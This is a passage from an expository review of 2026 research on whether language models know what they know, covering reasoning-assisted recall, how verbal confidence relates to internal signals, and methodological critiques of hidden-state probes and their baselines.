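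Reasoning can recover answers without any such hint. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same. They used two datasets of mostly simple factual questions, including questions about the same four relations as *Inside-Out*, and drew up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer for every model on both datasets, and nearly doubled it in some settings.

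Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The content of the reasoning also matters. With reasoning switched off, they recovered most of the benefit by giving the model the facts it had recalled while reasoning, except any statement that gave the answer. But a model can invent these intermediate facts, and reasoning that contained invented facts more often ended in a wrong answer.

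Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly, but at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. However, *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that their default reasoning is not their best for recalling facts. It also reports that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning, though such training changes the weights.

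### Who can use recognition without production

Someone who already has a list of candidate answers can use a model's ability to recognise the correct one. With access to output probabilities, they can rank the candidates by P(True). With access to hidden states and labelled questions of the same kind, they can train a probe that ranks them better. A search engine could supply the candidates without identifying the correct one, and the model would then only have to choose among them.

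A model's ability to recognise a correct answer is of little use to someone who has only the model's own answers, because a ranking method cannot choose a correct answer that the model never produced. It also does not help a user who asks a question and reads one reply. Reasoning is more useful to that user because it can turn some failures of recall into written answers without adding outside facts. The facts recovered this way are a latent usable capability in the full sense, but not a reliable one, since even with reasoning the strongest models in Calderon and colleagues' study failed to recall 11% to 12% of the facts.

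Recognition also matters when auditing what a model has retained. *Inside-Out* raises the possibility that undisclosed knowledge could surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information. Even if a private fact is absent from a thousand samples, the model may still retain it. An auditor who suspects this can add the fact to a list of plausible alternatives and see where the model ranks it. A high rank would be a reason to investigate further, but the auditor would also have to check whether another model, or a reader with no access to the fact, gives the same ranking.

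## Confidence that is computed inside but poorly put into words

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trace the practice of asking a model to state its confidence back to *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that ratings were better calibrated when the model first considered several possible answers. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that stated confidence was usually too high. It could also be incoherent, since a model might give one answer with 100% confidence and, when asked again, a different answer with 95%.

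These studies measured what models write. Two papers from March 2026 examined the computation behind it, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that a model evaluates its answer before anyone asks how confident it is, and later reports the result. Miao and Ungar conclude that the stated confidence is nearly unrelated to the model's internal estimate of its accuracy.

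### Tracing a rating through Gemma

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, Google's open 62-layer model. The model first answered trivia questions, getting 77% right. A new prompt then showed it each question with its own answer, followed by a line break, instructions to choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the text "Confidence:". The model wrote its rating immediately after the colon, without any reasoning. These ratings had an AUROC of 0.71.

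The order of the prompt matters because each position can draw only on earlier ones. At the line break after the answer, the model has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If the hidden state there already determines the rating, the model has computed its confidence unasked. The alternative is that it computes the rating at the final colon, by looking back at the question and answer. (The prompt does open by announcing an answer the model gave earlier, which may hint that a review is coming.)

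The researchers first built a steering vector from 25 trials rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance", subtracting the second group's average hidden state from the first's. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply encode whether an answer was right. Adding it at the line break raised the model's ratings on new questions and subtracting it lowered them, with the strongest effects at layers 21 to 25. Vectors built the same way for the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break, or at the last token before the answer, whose hidden state produces the answer's first token.

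The next experiment, called patching, tested whether the state at the line break could restore a lost rating. The researchers replaced the tokens of the answer with averages from other trials, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. They then put back the original hidden state at one position and one layer. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the token after it recovered none. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, but this result is not very informative because the model produces its rating directly from that position.

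To test whether the hidden state at the line break held confidence in the answer or the answer's content, the researchers copied that state from one question to another. Copying it from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the confidence rating, and copying in the other direction raised it. Both shifts were larger than the change caused by swapping states between questions with similar ratings. Since the questions and answers differed, the copied state must have carried something general, such as a level of confidence.

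Finally, the researchers used a shorter prompt, with few words between the answer and the rating, and blocked attention, the mechanism by which one position draws information from another. Blocking the final colon's access to the line break around layers 30 to 36 changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking its access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. At layers 22 to 28, blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%. The order of the layers suggests information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon.

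The line break is probably one of several routes, since about four in five ratings stayed the same when the researchers cut the link to it. With the original, longer prompt, cutting that link alone had no effect, perhaps because the instructions in between also carried the information. Patching and swapping gave similar results in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion weights. But replacing its state at the line break with an average did not disturb the ratings, and probes found information about confidence throughout the preceding reasoning.

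Even so, this is good evidence that a model uses an internal confidence signal when it writes a rating. Changing the signal moved the rating in the predicted direction, and equally large changes one token later did not. The weaker steering stayed within the natural variation between trials. The stronger steering went slightly outside it. The steered state had a cosine similarity of about 0.993 to the original, while natural pairs rarely fall below 0.998. The experiments don't show that the signal affects the answer, which is already complete by the line break. In separate work, some of the same researchers report that steering confidence can change whether a model declines to answer.

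### What the rating contains

A rating might be little more than token probability translated into words. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict Gemma's ratings from six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and the lowest. Together these explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38% at layer 40, the best layer:

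$$R^2_{unique} = R^2_{both} - R^2_{token} = 0.48 - 0.10 = 0.38$$

Layer 40 comes well after the layers where steering the line break worked best, so the 38% measures what a regression can decode there, not what steering changed. The figure also depends on the regression's settings. In another analysis, the state at the line break explained about 75% of the variance, while the state just before the answer explained about 20%.

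Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra variance as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The extra variance does show that the rating doesn't only repeat token probability, but it need not carry information about whether the answer is correct. If a model gave random ratings and a hidden state fixed them in advance, that state would explain all of the variance in the ratings without helping to predict errors.

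Token probability predicted correctness slightly better than the rating did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. The ratings were also only moderately stable. Gemma's ratings when it first answered correlated at 0.63 with its ratings when it saw the same answers again. Some of what the hidden state predicts may therefore be the effect of a particular prompt.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

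Miao and Ungar compared the internal signal that best predicts accuracy with the one that predicts stated confidence. They studied models from three families, with 7 to 8 billion weights. In three separate prompts, they asked each model to solve a problem, to state how confident it was that it could solve it, or to do both. They measured accuracy on each question as the share of correct answers in 50 samples.

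In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, predictions from a linear probe at the end of the solve-only prompt correlated with accuracy at 0.80. Another probe, trained on the confidence-only prompt, predicted the confidence the model would state. On held-out questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes, it was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs for a faithful rating but fails to use it when it writes one.

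Orthogonal directions alone do not establish this. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the model's chance of being right and the confidence it will state. The accuracy probe uses only the first number, so its weights are (1, 0), and the confidence probe uses only the second, so its weights are (0, 1) and the cosine similarity between the two probes is 0.

| Question | Hidden state | Accuracy probe | Confidence probe |
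|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.20, 0.84) | 20% | 84% |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.88) | 40% | 88% |
| 3 | (0.60, 0.92) | 60% | 92% |
| 4 | (0.80, 0.96) | 80% | 96% |

The two readings nevertheless have a correlation of 1. The stated confidence is much too high, but it ranks the questions perfectly. Subtracting 0.80 and multiplying by 5 would correct it exactly, without access to any hidden state.

For probe weights $w$ and $v$, the correlation between the readings is

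$$\text{corr} = \frac{w^{\top}\Sigma v}{\sqrt{(w^{\top}\Sigma w)(v^{\top}\Sigma v)}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how their entries vary together. The formula for cosine similarity is the same with $\Sigma$ left out. The two always agree only if all the entries vary independently and by the same amount. Real hidden states are nowhere near this. Miao and Ungar report that 200 dimensions hold more than 96% of the variance in states that have thousands. In a space that large, two directions picked at random also have a cosine similarity close to 0.

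The example is slightly oversimplified. Many different probes would fit it perfectly, and the kind Miao and Ungar used, which penalises large weights, would find the same direction for both quantities. If each number also varies a little on its own, probes with enough data and a weak penalty will end up close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the correlation stays close to 1.

The result also depends on how a direction is defined. Another method subtracts the average hidden state for low-scoring questions from the average for high-scoring ones. In the example, this gives the same direction, (0.40, 0.08), for both accuracy and stated confidence, so their cosine similarity is 1. When Miao and Ungar used this method with the confidence-only prompt, the similarity reached +0.26.

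They did anticipate that comparing single directions might miss shared structure, and ran four further analyses on groups of up to ten directions. Only two of the four analyses could have detected the kind of correlation in the example.

| Analysis | Result | Detects the correlation in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| Average angle between the two groups of directions | 76° to 80°, close to the 79° for random groups | No |
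| Removing one group and predicting the other quantity | Stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance, accuracy 72% to 96% | No |
| Strongest correlation between readings from the two groups | At most 0.40, mostly 0.23 to 0.36 | Yes |
| Predicting one quantity from the other's directions | At most 5.6% of the variance | Yes |

Miao and Ungar consider the removal test their strongest evidence. In the example, though, deleting the first number would leave the second unchanged, so the confidence probe would work exactly as before. The last two rows are better evidence that the signals are only weakly related in this model. But the accuracy directions alone accounted for only 17% to 28% of the variance in accuracy, so they contained less accuracy information to share than the correlation of 0.80 suggests.

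The two March papers are compatible if the signal that drives the rating is not the best predictor of correctness. A model might base its rating mostly on how familiar the subject of a question seems. Changing that signal would change the rating, as steering did in Gemma, but a probe trained on correctness could still find a better predictor elsewhere. Gemma's results fit this pattern, since average token probability predicts correctness better than the rating does but explains only 8% of the variance in the rating.

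The experiments also measured different judgements, and a model could do one well and the other badly. Gemma rated an answer it could see, while the models Miao and Ungar tested rated their chance of solving a problem they had not yet attempted.

### Joint prompting and the steering repair

When Miao and Ungar asked for a solution and a rating together, the relationship between the two directions reversed. Their cosine similarity, computed from differences between averages, fell as low as −0.63, compared with a high of +0.26 for the confidence-only prompt. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem resembles engagement inside the model, and so raises confidence on the questions hardest for it.

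But the joint prompt in the paper's appendix asks for the confidence before the solution, and the analysis uses hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The reversal therefore cannot come from reasoning the model has written out, though it may come from preparing to solve the problem or from the different wording. The reversal also doesn't show how much worse the ratings themselves become. A direct test would compare the AUROC of the ratings under the two prompts.

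Miao and Ungar then tried to make the written rating match the accuracy probe. They first built a steering vector by comparing high and low ratings of the same question. To get these ratings, they used 11 versions of the confidence-only prompt, ranging from one with strong warnings against overconfidence to one with no added note. Using the same question controls for its difficulty, but the vector may partly encode an instruction to be cautious. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering and ranged from 18% to 86% as the vector's strength varied. Vectors built on mathematics problems also worked on general knowledge questions.

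The repair starts with the accuracy probe, which uses the model's state to predict its chance of solving the problem. A curve fitted on validation questions then gives the steering strength that should produce a matching rating, and the model writes its rating in a separate run at that strength. Averaging 50 such ratings per question gave the following calibration errors on mathematics problems.

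| Model | ECE without steering | ECE with steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

The gains are large, but they are weak evidence that the model has begun to report its own knowledge. The method applies the same steering vector to every question, and the probe's output sets its strength. As with KAPPA, the information comes from a probe trained on labelled answers, so the written number is mostly a copy of the probe's output, which a user with access to the probe could read directly. To show that steering adds something, Miao and Ungar's results table would need to include the probe's own predictions and stated confidence recalibrated with the same labels, and it includes neither.

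### A forecaster whose words rank as well as its probe

Whether a poor confidence rating hides useful information depends on whether its ranking is wrong or only its scale. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) measured both in models that forecast news events. The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, answers questions such as which court will hold a hearing. Its prompts usually include news articles, and it writes out its reasoning before giving an answer and a probability. The researchers trained a probe on how the hidden states at layer 21 vary together across the text.

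On 3,020 forecasts, the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Forecasts that the model stated at about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right only 44% of the time. But the AUROC was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities, so the stated probabilities ranked the forecasts as well as the probe did, and only their scale was wrong. A simple recalibration might have closed much of the gap in calibration error.

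Two general-purpose models from the GLM family, with unchanged weights, showed a wider gap.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

The probes for the GLM models used the reasoning as well as the prompt, and the reasoning sometimes revealed the answer or a probability. With those cases removed, the probe's AUROC advantage over the model's stated confidence was 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with an interval that included zero, and 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, with an interval from 0.069 to 0.149. So only the GLM-4.5-Air result is clear evidence that the model's internal signal gives a better ranking than its stated confidence.

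Even a better ranking from the probe may partly reflect the prompt, because a probe could do well by detecting whether the articles contained a likely answer. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, but only 26% to 33% when they did not. The probe also has an advantage in calibration because it learned its scale from thousands of labelled forecasts, while the model has to state a probability without seeing those results.

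### Stated confidence and token probability in 30 models

The weak link between Gemma's ratings and its token probabilities is typical of a much wider range of models. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed options, they asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the rating with the softmax probability of the chosen option. On two tasks with free answers, they used semantic entropy instead of softmax probability. Their "internal" confidence is therefore computed from the model's outputs, not its hidden states.

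Within individual fixed-option tasks, the correlation between the two signals across questions averaged only 0.135. When the researchers averaged each signal within each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation between those averages was 0.483. Such averages can hide how weakly the signals agree on individual questions, which matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

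The correlation can be low simply because a model writes 9 for almost every answer, which makes its rating about as uninformative as signal A. Zhang and colleagues found that such bunching explained much of the variation between settings. More varied ratings tended to correlate better with token probability but were further from it in value. Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher average correlation than base models (0.172 against 0.118, a difference that could be due to chance), but their stated confidence was worse calibrated (ECE of 0.287 against 0.191).

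Changes to the prompt mostly changed how confident the models sounded. Praise, criticism and irrelevant text all raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability. Telling the models to report the probabilities from their final layer did not help significantly. A model may be unable to follow this instruction, because the text it reads when it writes a rating does not include the final probabilities for its answer.

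Stated confidence may still be useful. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1-nano, the researchers sampled 16 answers per question. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a vote weighted by stated confidence. The simple vote used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, so some of the difference may come from the prompt. A rating that disagrees with token probability could be noisy, or it could contain extra information about the answer, so token probability should not be treated as the correct value for stated confidence.

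### Reasoning before the rating

Longer reasoning can make stated confidence much more informative. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) gave 270 questions on facts and mathematics to a 32-billion-weight version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They controlled how long it reasoned by cutting it off or adding "Wait" to make it continue. The model gave its answer and confidence only after the reasoning.

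With no reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Better answers cannot fully explain the improvement, because on factual questions 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy hardly changed, from 51% to 53%.

This seems to contradict the reversal that Miao and Ungar found under joint prompting, but the tasks came in a different order. Their models had to give a rating before solving the problem, while DeepSeek R1 could take its written reasoning into account. In Podolak and Verma's illustration, the model is asked where Charles Babbage was born and writes out its hesitation between Cambridge and London before stating 80% confidence in Cambridge.

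Podolak and Verma draw a stronger conclusion, that the model has no hidden confidence to report and must explore possible answers before it can judge its own. Their evidence is that another model could reconstruct similar confidence scores from the written reasoning alone. This shows that the text contains enough information to produce the rating, but the hidden states may also have held that information earlier. When the model rates its confidence poorly without reasoning, it may have a useful signal that it doesn't express, or cutting off its usual reasoning may have put it in an unfamiliar situation.

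Sarfati and colleagues found that reasoning made almost no difference to the confidence of a larger forecaster, with 32 billion weights. They made it answer immediately and compared its stated confidence with what it gave after reasoning. The rank correlation between the two was 0.90 on the main test set, with no systematic shift. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The forecaster's training had rewarded it for good probabilities. Reasoning can help a model recall a competing answer to a trivia question or find a mistake in mathematics, but it cannot reveal an outcome that the articles leave open.

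Probing DeepSeek R1's hidden states before it reasons would test Podolak and Verma's conclusion directly. Results from other models are mixed. Probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe also used states from that point. But Ashok and May's probes for errors in Llama-3.1-8B did little better than chance.

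## Whether a probe reads the model, the question or its own training labels

A probe that predicts a model's errors before the model answers can get its information from the question, the model or the probe's own training labels. Almost any model will struggle with a question about an obscure village, so the wording alone may predict failure. The hidden states may also contain information about this particular model, such as whether it has recalled the fact. The probe can also learn a rule from its labels that the model never contained. Only information specific to the model would count as self-knowledge in the ordinary sense.

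### Predicting one model's errors from another model's states

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested for such information by training probes to predict one model's correctness from the hidden states of several models. With Qwen2.5-7B as the target, they marked each of its answers right or wrong and trained a linear probe to predict the mark from Qwen's own states at the last token of the question. They then ran the same questions through Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and trained probes to predict Qwen's marks from those models' states. Another probe used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for tasks such as search. They repeated the procedure with Llama and Gemma as targets.

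The "premium gap" is the advantage of the target's own states over the best outside source:

$$\text{premium gap} = AUROC_{own} - \max(AUROC_{outside})$$

The scores are averages over every fifth layer. The questions came from three factual datasets and two sets of mathematics problems. The models answered the factual questions from memory.

| Target | Factual, all questions | Factual, results differ | Mathematics, all questions | Mathematics, results differ |
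|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to 0.012 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

On the full sets, only Gemma had an advantage, and only on factual questions. This result is ambiguous because Gemma's states were also unusually good at predicting the other models' results. Gemma may simply represent questions in a way that makes their difficulty easier to decode.

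Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a real difference. On the factual sets, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of questions on average. At that rate, a probe that perfectly detected whether Llama would be right would also predict Qwen's result 80% of the time, with no access to Qwen. So the researchers kept the probes trained on all questions, but scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The target's own states now had a statistically significant advantage in all nine factual comparisons, but still had none in mathematics.

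The factual advantage is small. The paper's headline figure of about 5% is the share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score that the model's own probe closes, not a gain of five points in AUROC. The probes were also weak on these questions. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the published difference of 0.034 is 6.8% of the remaining distance, so the best outside probe must have scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. The same calculation gives own-state probes scores of roughly 0.50 to 0.57 in all nine comparisons. On the full TriviaQA set, Gemma's own probe scored about 0.75, and most of that performance evidently came from information that other models' states also provide.

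Selecting questions this way also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. In training, a probe on Llama's states can learn that Llama's chance of success is a good guide to Qwen's, but on the selected questions this guide is always wrong. Qwen's own probe could therefore do better even if only Llama's states contained private information. The gap is still evidence that some model's states carry information specific to it, since probes with access only to shared information should do about equally well. One could find out whose information it is by adding Qwen's states to a probe that already has Llama's and measuring the improvement on all questions.

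The pattern across layers fits an explanation based on recall. Ashuach and colleagues found almost no factual advantage in the early layers, but it became reliably positive about 25% to 40% of the way through the network and then grew. They found no consistent advantage for mathematics at any depth, perhaps because difficulty depends more on the structure of a problem than on what a particular model has memorised. The evidence for this is stronger on MATH, which had more than 2,500 questions per comparison, than on the other mathematics set, GSM1K, which had 142 to 216. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, had a significant advantage on two of the three factual sets but not the third.

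A probe that detects whether a model has recalled something also may not detect whether it is true. Ashuach and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chi and colleagues, which found that a model's states look much the same whether it retrieves a right association or a wrong one. A probe could therefore detect that the model has found nothing, but miss a misconception that it recalls fluently.

### What the wording gives away

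Much of what a probe detects is the question's topic. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept a substantial part of their success on factual questions and on MATH.

Ghosh and colleagues fixed their hypotheses and pass rules in advance for an October 2026 audit that compared their probes with a bag-of-words classifier. The probes predicted whether ten sampled answers would disagree in meaning, which is related to correctness but not the same. The classifier had no access to hidden states and used only the words in the question, ignoring their order and giving more weight to rare ones.

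For each combination of model and question set, the audit looked for the earliest layer at which the probe was informative, meaning that its AUROC was at least 0.65 both there and at the next depth tested. For factual questions, this was usually the first or second layer. In 9 of the 11 factual combinations that passed the audit's checks, the bag-of-words classifier did at least as well as the probe at that layer, so the probe's early success is weak evidence that a model registers almost at once whether it knows the answer.

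The probes did better deeper in the network. At its best layer, each of the 11 beat the bag-of-words classifier, by 0.037 to 0.134. These leads are somewhat inflated because each is the best of 21 depths, measured on at most 100 questions. The researchers added the 21-depth comparison after their pre-registered test at five depths gave a borderline result. On the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, individual words were much less informative (0.495 to 0.627), and the probe beat the bag-of-words classifier at its earliest informative layer in all four combinations.

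Other classifiers that use only information about the question can be stronger baselines than a bag of words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared each probe with the best of four such classifiers. One used the question's words, and another used features such as its length and any year it mentioned. A third added the subject area, and the fourth also added a label for expected difficulty. On 784 factual questions, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B predicted correct answers only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier, a difference within the variation between test folds. On the obscure facts alone, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate.

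On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B led by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B. Size does not explain the difference, since Llama's falls between those of the two Qwen models. Kazei points out that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, but the models differ in too many other ways to show that this caused the gap. How much a probe adds beyond the question itself has to be measured separately for each model.

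### Before and after the answer

Results also depend on when the probe reads the model. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, from July 2026, studied five open models with up to 32 billion weights. Each model received a prompt about its chance of success, answered the question, then received a prompt about the chance that its answer was right. Linear probes read the last token of each confidence prompt and had these AUROC scores:

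| Domain | Before answering | Before answering, trained to imitate the later probe | After answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

States after the answer were more informative in every domain. Working out an answer may produce new evidence about whether it is right. But the later state also contains the answer, so a probe may pick up features of the answer's form, such as the fragments and half-finished conclusions that indicated wrong answers in Villuri and colleagues' experiment.

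For the middle column, the researchers used the same states as for the first but trained the predictor to reproduce the later probe's probabilities instead of right-or-wrong labels. This closed more than half of the difference between the early and late probes in each domain. The states before the answer therefore contained more information than the first probe had found, and its lower score was partly due to its training. The two predictors also used different kinds of regression, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

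The probes were usually best calibrated somewhere between layers 16 and 24 and often got worse towards the end, so a reading from the last layer alone can understate what a model computes. The researchers tested only every eighth layer, and the models differ in depth, so layer 20 is past the middle of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers but less than a third of the way through Qwen3-32B's 64. They also took both readings after asking the model for its confidence, so the readings don't show what the states contain without that request. Kumaran and colleagues could examine this in Gemma because they took their reading before the request.

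### Through the question or through the answer

A probe that reads the answer's tokens can also pick up information from the question. In January 2026, Luo, Peng and colleagues separated these two sources in 12 models in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*. For the question "What is the capital of South Carolina?", for example, they blocked all later positions from using information from "South Carolina" and "capital" in every layer up to the one the probe read. They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's classification of the answer, and answer-anchored if it didn't.

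The two groups are defined by their different responses to the block, so two further tests provide better evidence. In the first, the researchers replaced the question's subject with one from another question, and the probe's verdict changed far more often in question-anchored cases. In the second, they removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The verdicts barely shifted in answer-anchored cases but shifted substantially in question-anchored cases.

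"Columbia" is correct if the question asks for the capital of South Carolina, but not if it asks for the capital of Ohio. If a probe's verdict on a bare "Columbia" stays the same when the question is removed, it cannot depend on whether the answer fits the question. It must reflect something else, such as how familiar or plausible the answer looks. A longer answer may contain enough information to be checked without the question. In Luo and colleagues' example, the model goes on to mention the South Carolina State House, so the answer itself names the state.

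Question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to concern better-known subjects. This suggests that the probe compares question and answer mainly where the model has relevant knowledge, and otherwise relies on how the answer looks. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, combining two probes, each specialised for one kind of case, raised the AUROC on Llama-3-8B from 0.702 with a single probe to 0.746.

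### A frozen probe in a conversation

A probe can also stop tracking correctness when the context changes. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a linear probe on a model's first answers to 200 trivia questions, then applied it without retraining to the answers the model gave after the user replied. The user either asked again, agreed, proposed a wrong answer or supplied the right one.

When the user only asked Qwen2.5-7B again, 81 answers were wrong both times. The probe's scores for these answers rose by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, though they should have stayed about the same if the probe measured truth. The probe had fitted its training questions perfectly, so the scores for these wrong answers started near zero and had almost no room to fall. On questions outside the probe's training set, the rise was still 0.32.

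The probe's scores also rose for answers that changed from wrong to right and fell for answers that changed from right to wrong, so they were still related to correctness, but more weakly. After the user proposed a wrong answer, the AUROC of both the probe and token probability dropped sharply on held-out questions.

| Signal | AUROC for the first answer | AUROC after the user proposes a wrong answer |
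|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Token probability | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |

Tran interprets the probe's score as a sign of which answer the model keeps, not of which answer is true. The evidence for this comes mostly from one model. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise on held-out questions, and four other models showed no consistent rise, even though their probes ranked first answers fairly well (0.69 to 0.85). A frozen probe can evidently fail in more than one way as a conversation continues, even if it scores well on first answers.

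### What the labels teach the probe

Two probes can give opposite results when applied to the same hidden states. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong solutions to hard mathematics problems by the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. They restarted the model from many points in each solution to distinguish near misses, where another continuation could always have succeeded, from solutions that a particular step had made unrecoverable.

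A probe trained on whether the final answer was right scored the unrecoverable solution above the near miss in 76% of pairs. Another probe, trained on how often restarts of wrong solutions succeeded, did so in only 40% of pairs. The probes also differed in design and training schedule, so the labels may not be the only cause of the gap. Still, neither ranking can be taken as the model's own assessment of how badly a solution has failed.

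Labels based on a model's stated confidence depend on the prompt. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, numerical ratings were barely related to whether a model chose to answer or pass. Ratings given as one of five phrases did little better, with a rank correlation of 0.25 with those choices and 0.13 with the numerical ratings. Both were far below 0.60, the threshold the researchers had set in advance as evidence of a stable quantity. A probe trained to predict one of these measures would largely be learning how the model responds to one prompt.

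Labels can also enter through recalibration. In the same audit, raw stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.086 with the probe's reading. After the researchers recalibrated both signals separately for each model and question set, the correlation rose to 0.83. Most of this agreement came from differences in difficulty between the sets, because the recalibration had given both signals each set's average result. Calibration error did not reveal the problem, since it was almost the same for stated confidence (0.036), the probe (0.037) and agreement among samples (0.043), even though stated confidence was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones.

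Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn from labels alone. They studied probes that identify a word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word an arbitrary label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The hidden states have no reason to encode arbitrary labels, so success shows that the probe can memorise which word has which label. They call the difference between the two results selectivity:

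$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with 90% accuracy on the real task and 85% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes for ELMo, an earlier language model, had low selectivity. Considering selectivity also changed which layer looked best, because probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second but much less selective.

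A useful control for a correctness probe assigns arbitrary marks according to something that recurs across questions, such as their topic. For example, every question about record labels could count as "right" and every question about marriages as "wrong". If the probe learns this rule as easily as it learns real correctness, its original score may show little more than that hidden states encode the topic. Randomly shuffling the right-or-wrong marks of unrelated questions doesn't provide a useful control, because nothing learned in training can predict the marks of new questions and any probe will score about 0.5.

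Shuffling was more informative in Tran's experiment because the same questions were repeated in the second turn. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on shuffled marks showed almost no rise on persistent errors. But in three other models, between 29% and 59% of the shuffled probes showed a rise at least as large as that of the probe trained on the real marks, so the effect in those models could easily have come from the fitting procedure.

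### Decodable information that the model does not use

A selective probe on a model's own states may still find information the model doesn't use. Belinkov (2022) emphasises in the review *Probing Classifiers* that a probe is trained separately from the model, so its accuracy shows that the states correlate with a property, but not whether the model uses it.

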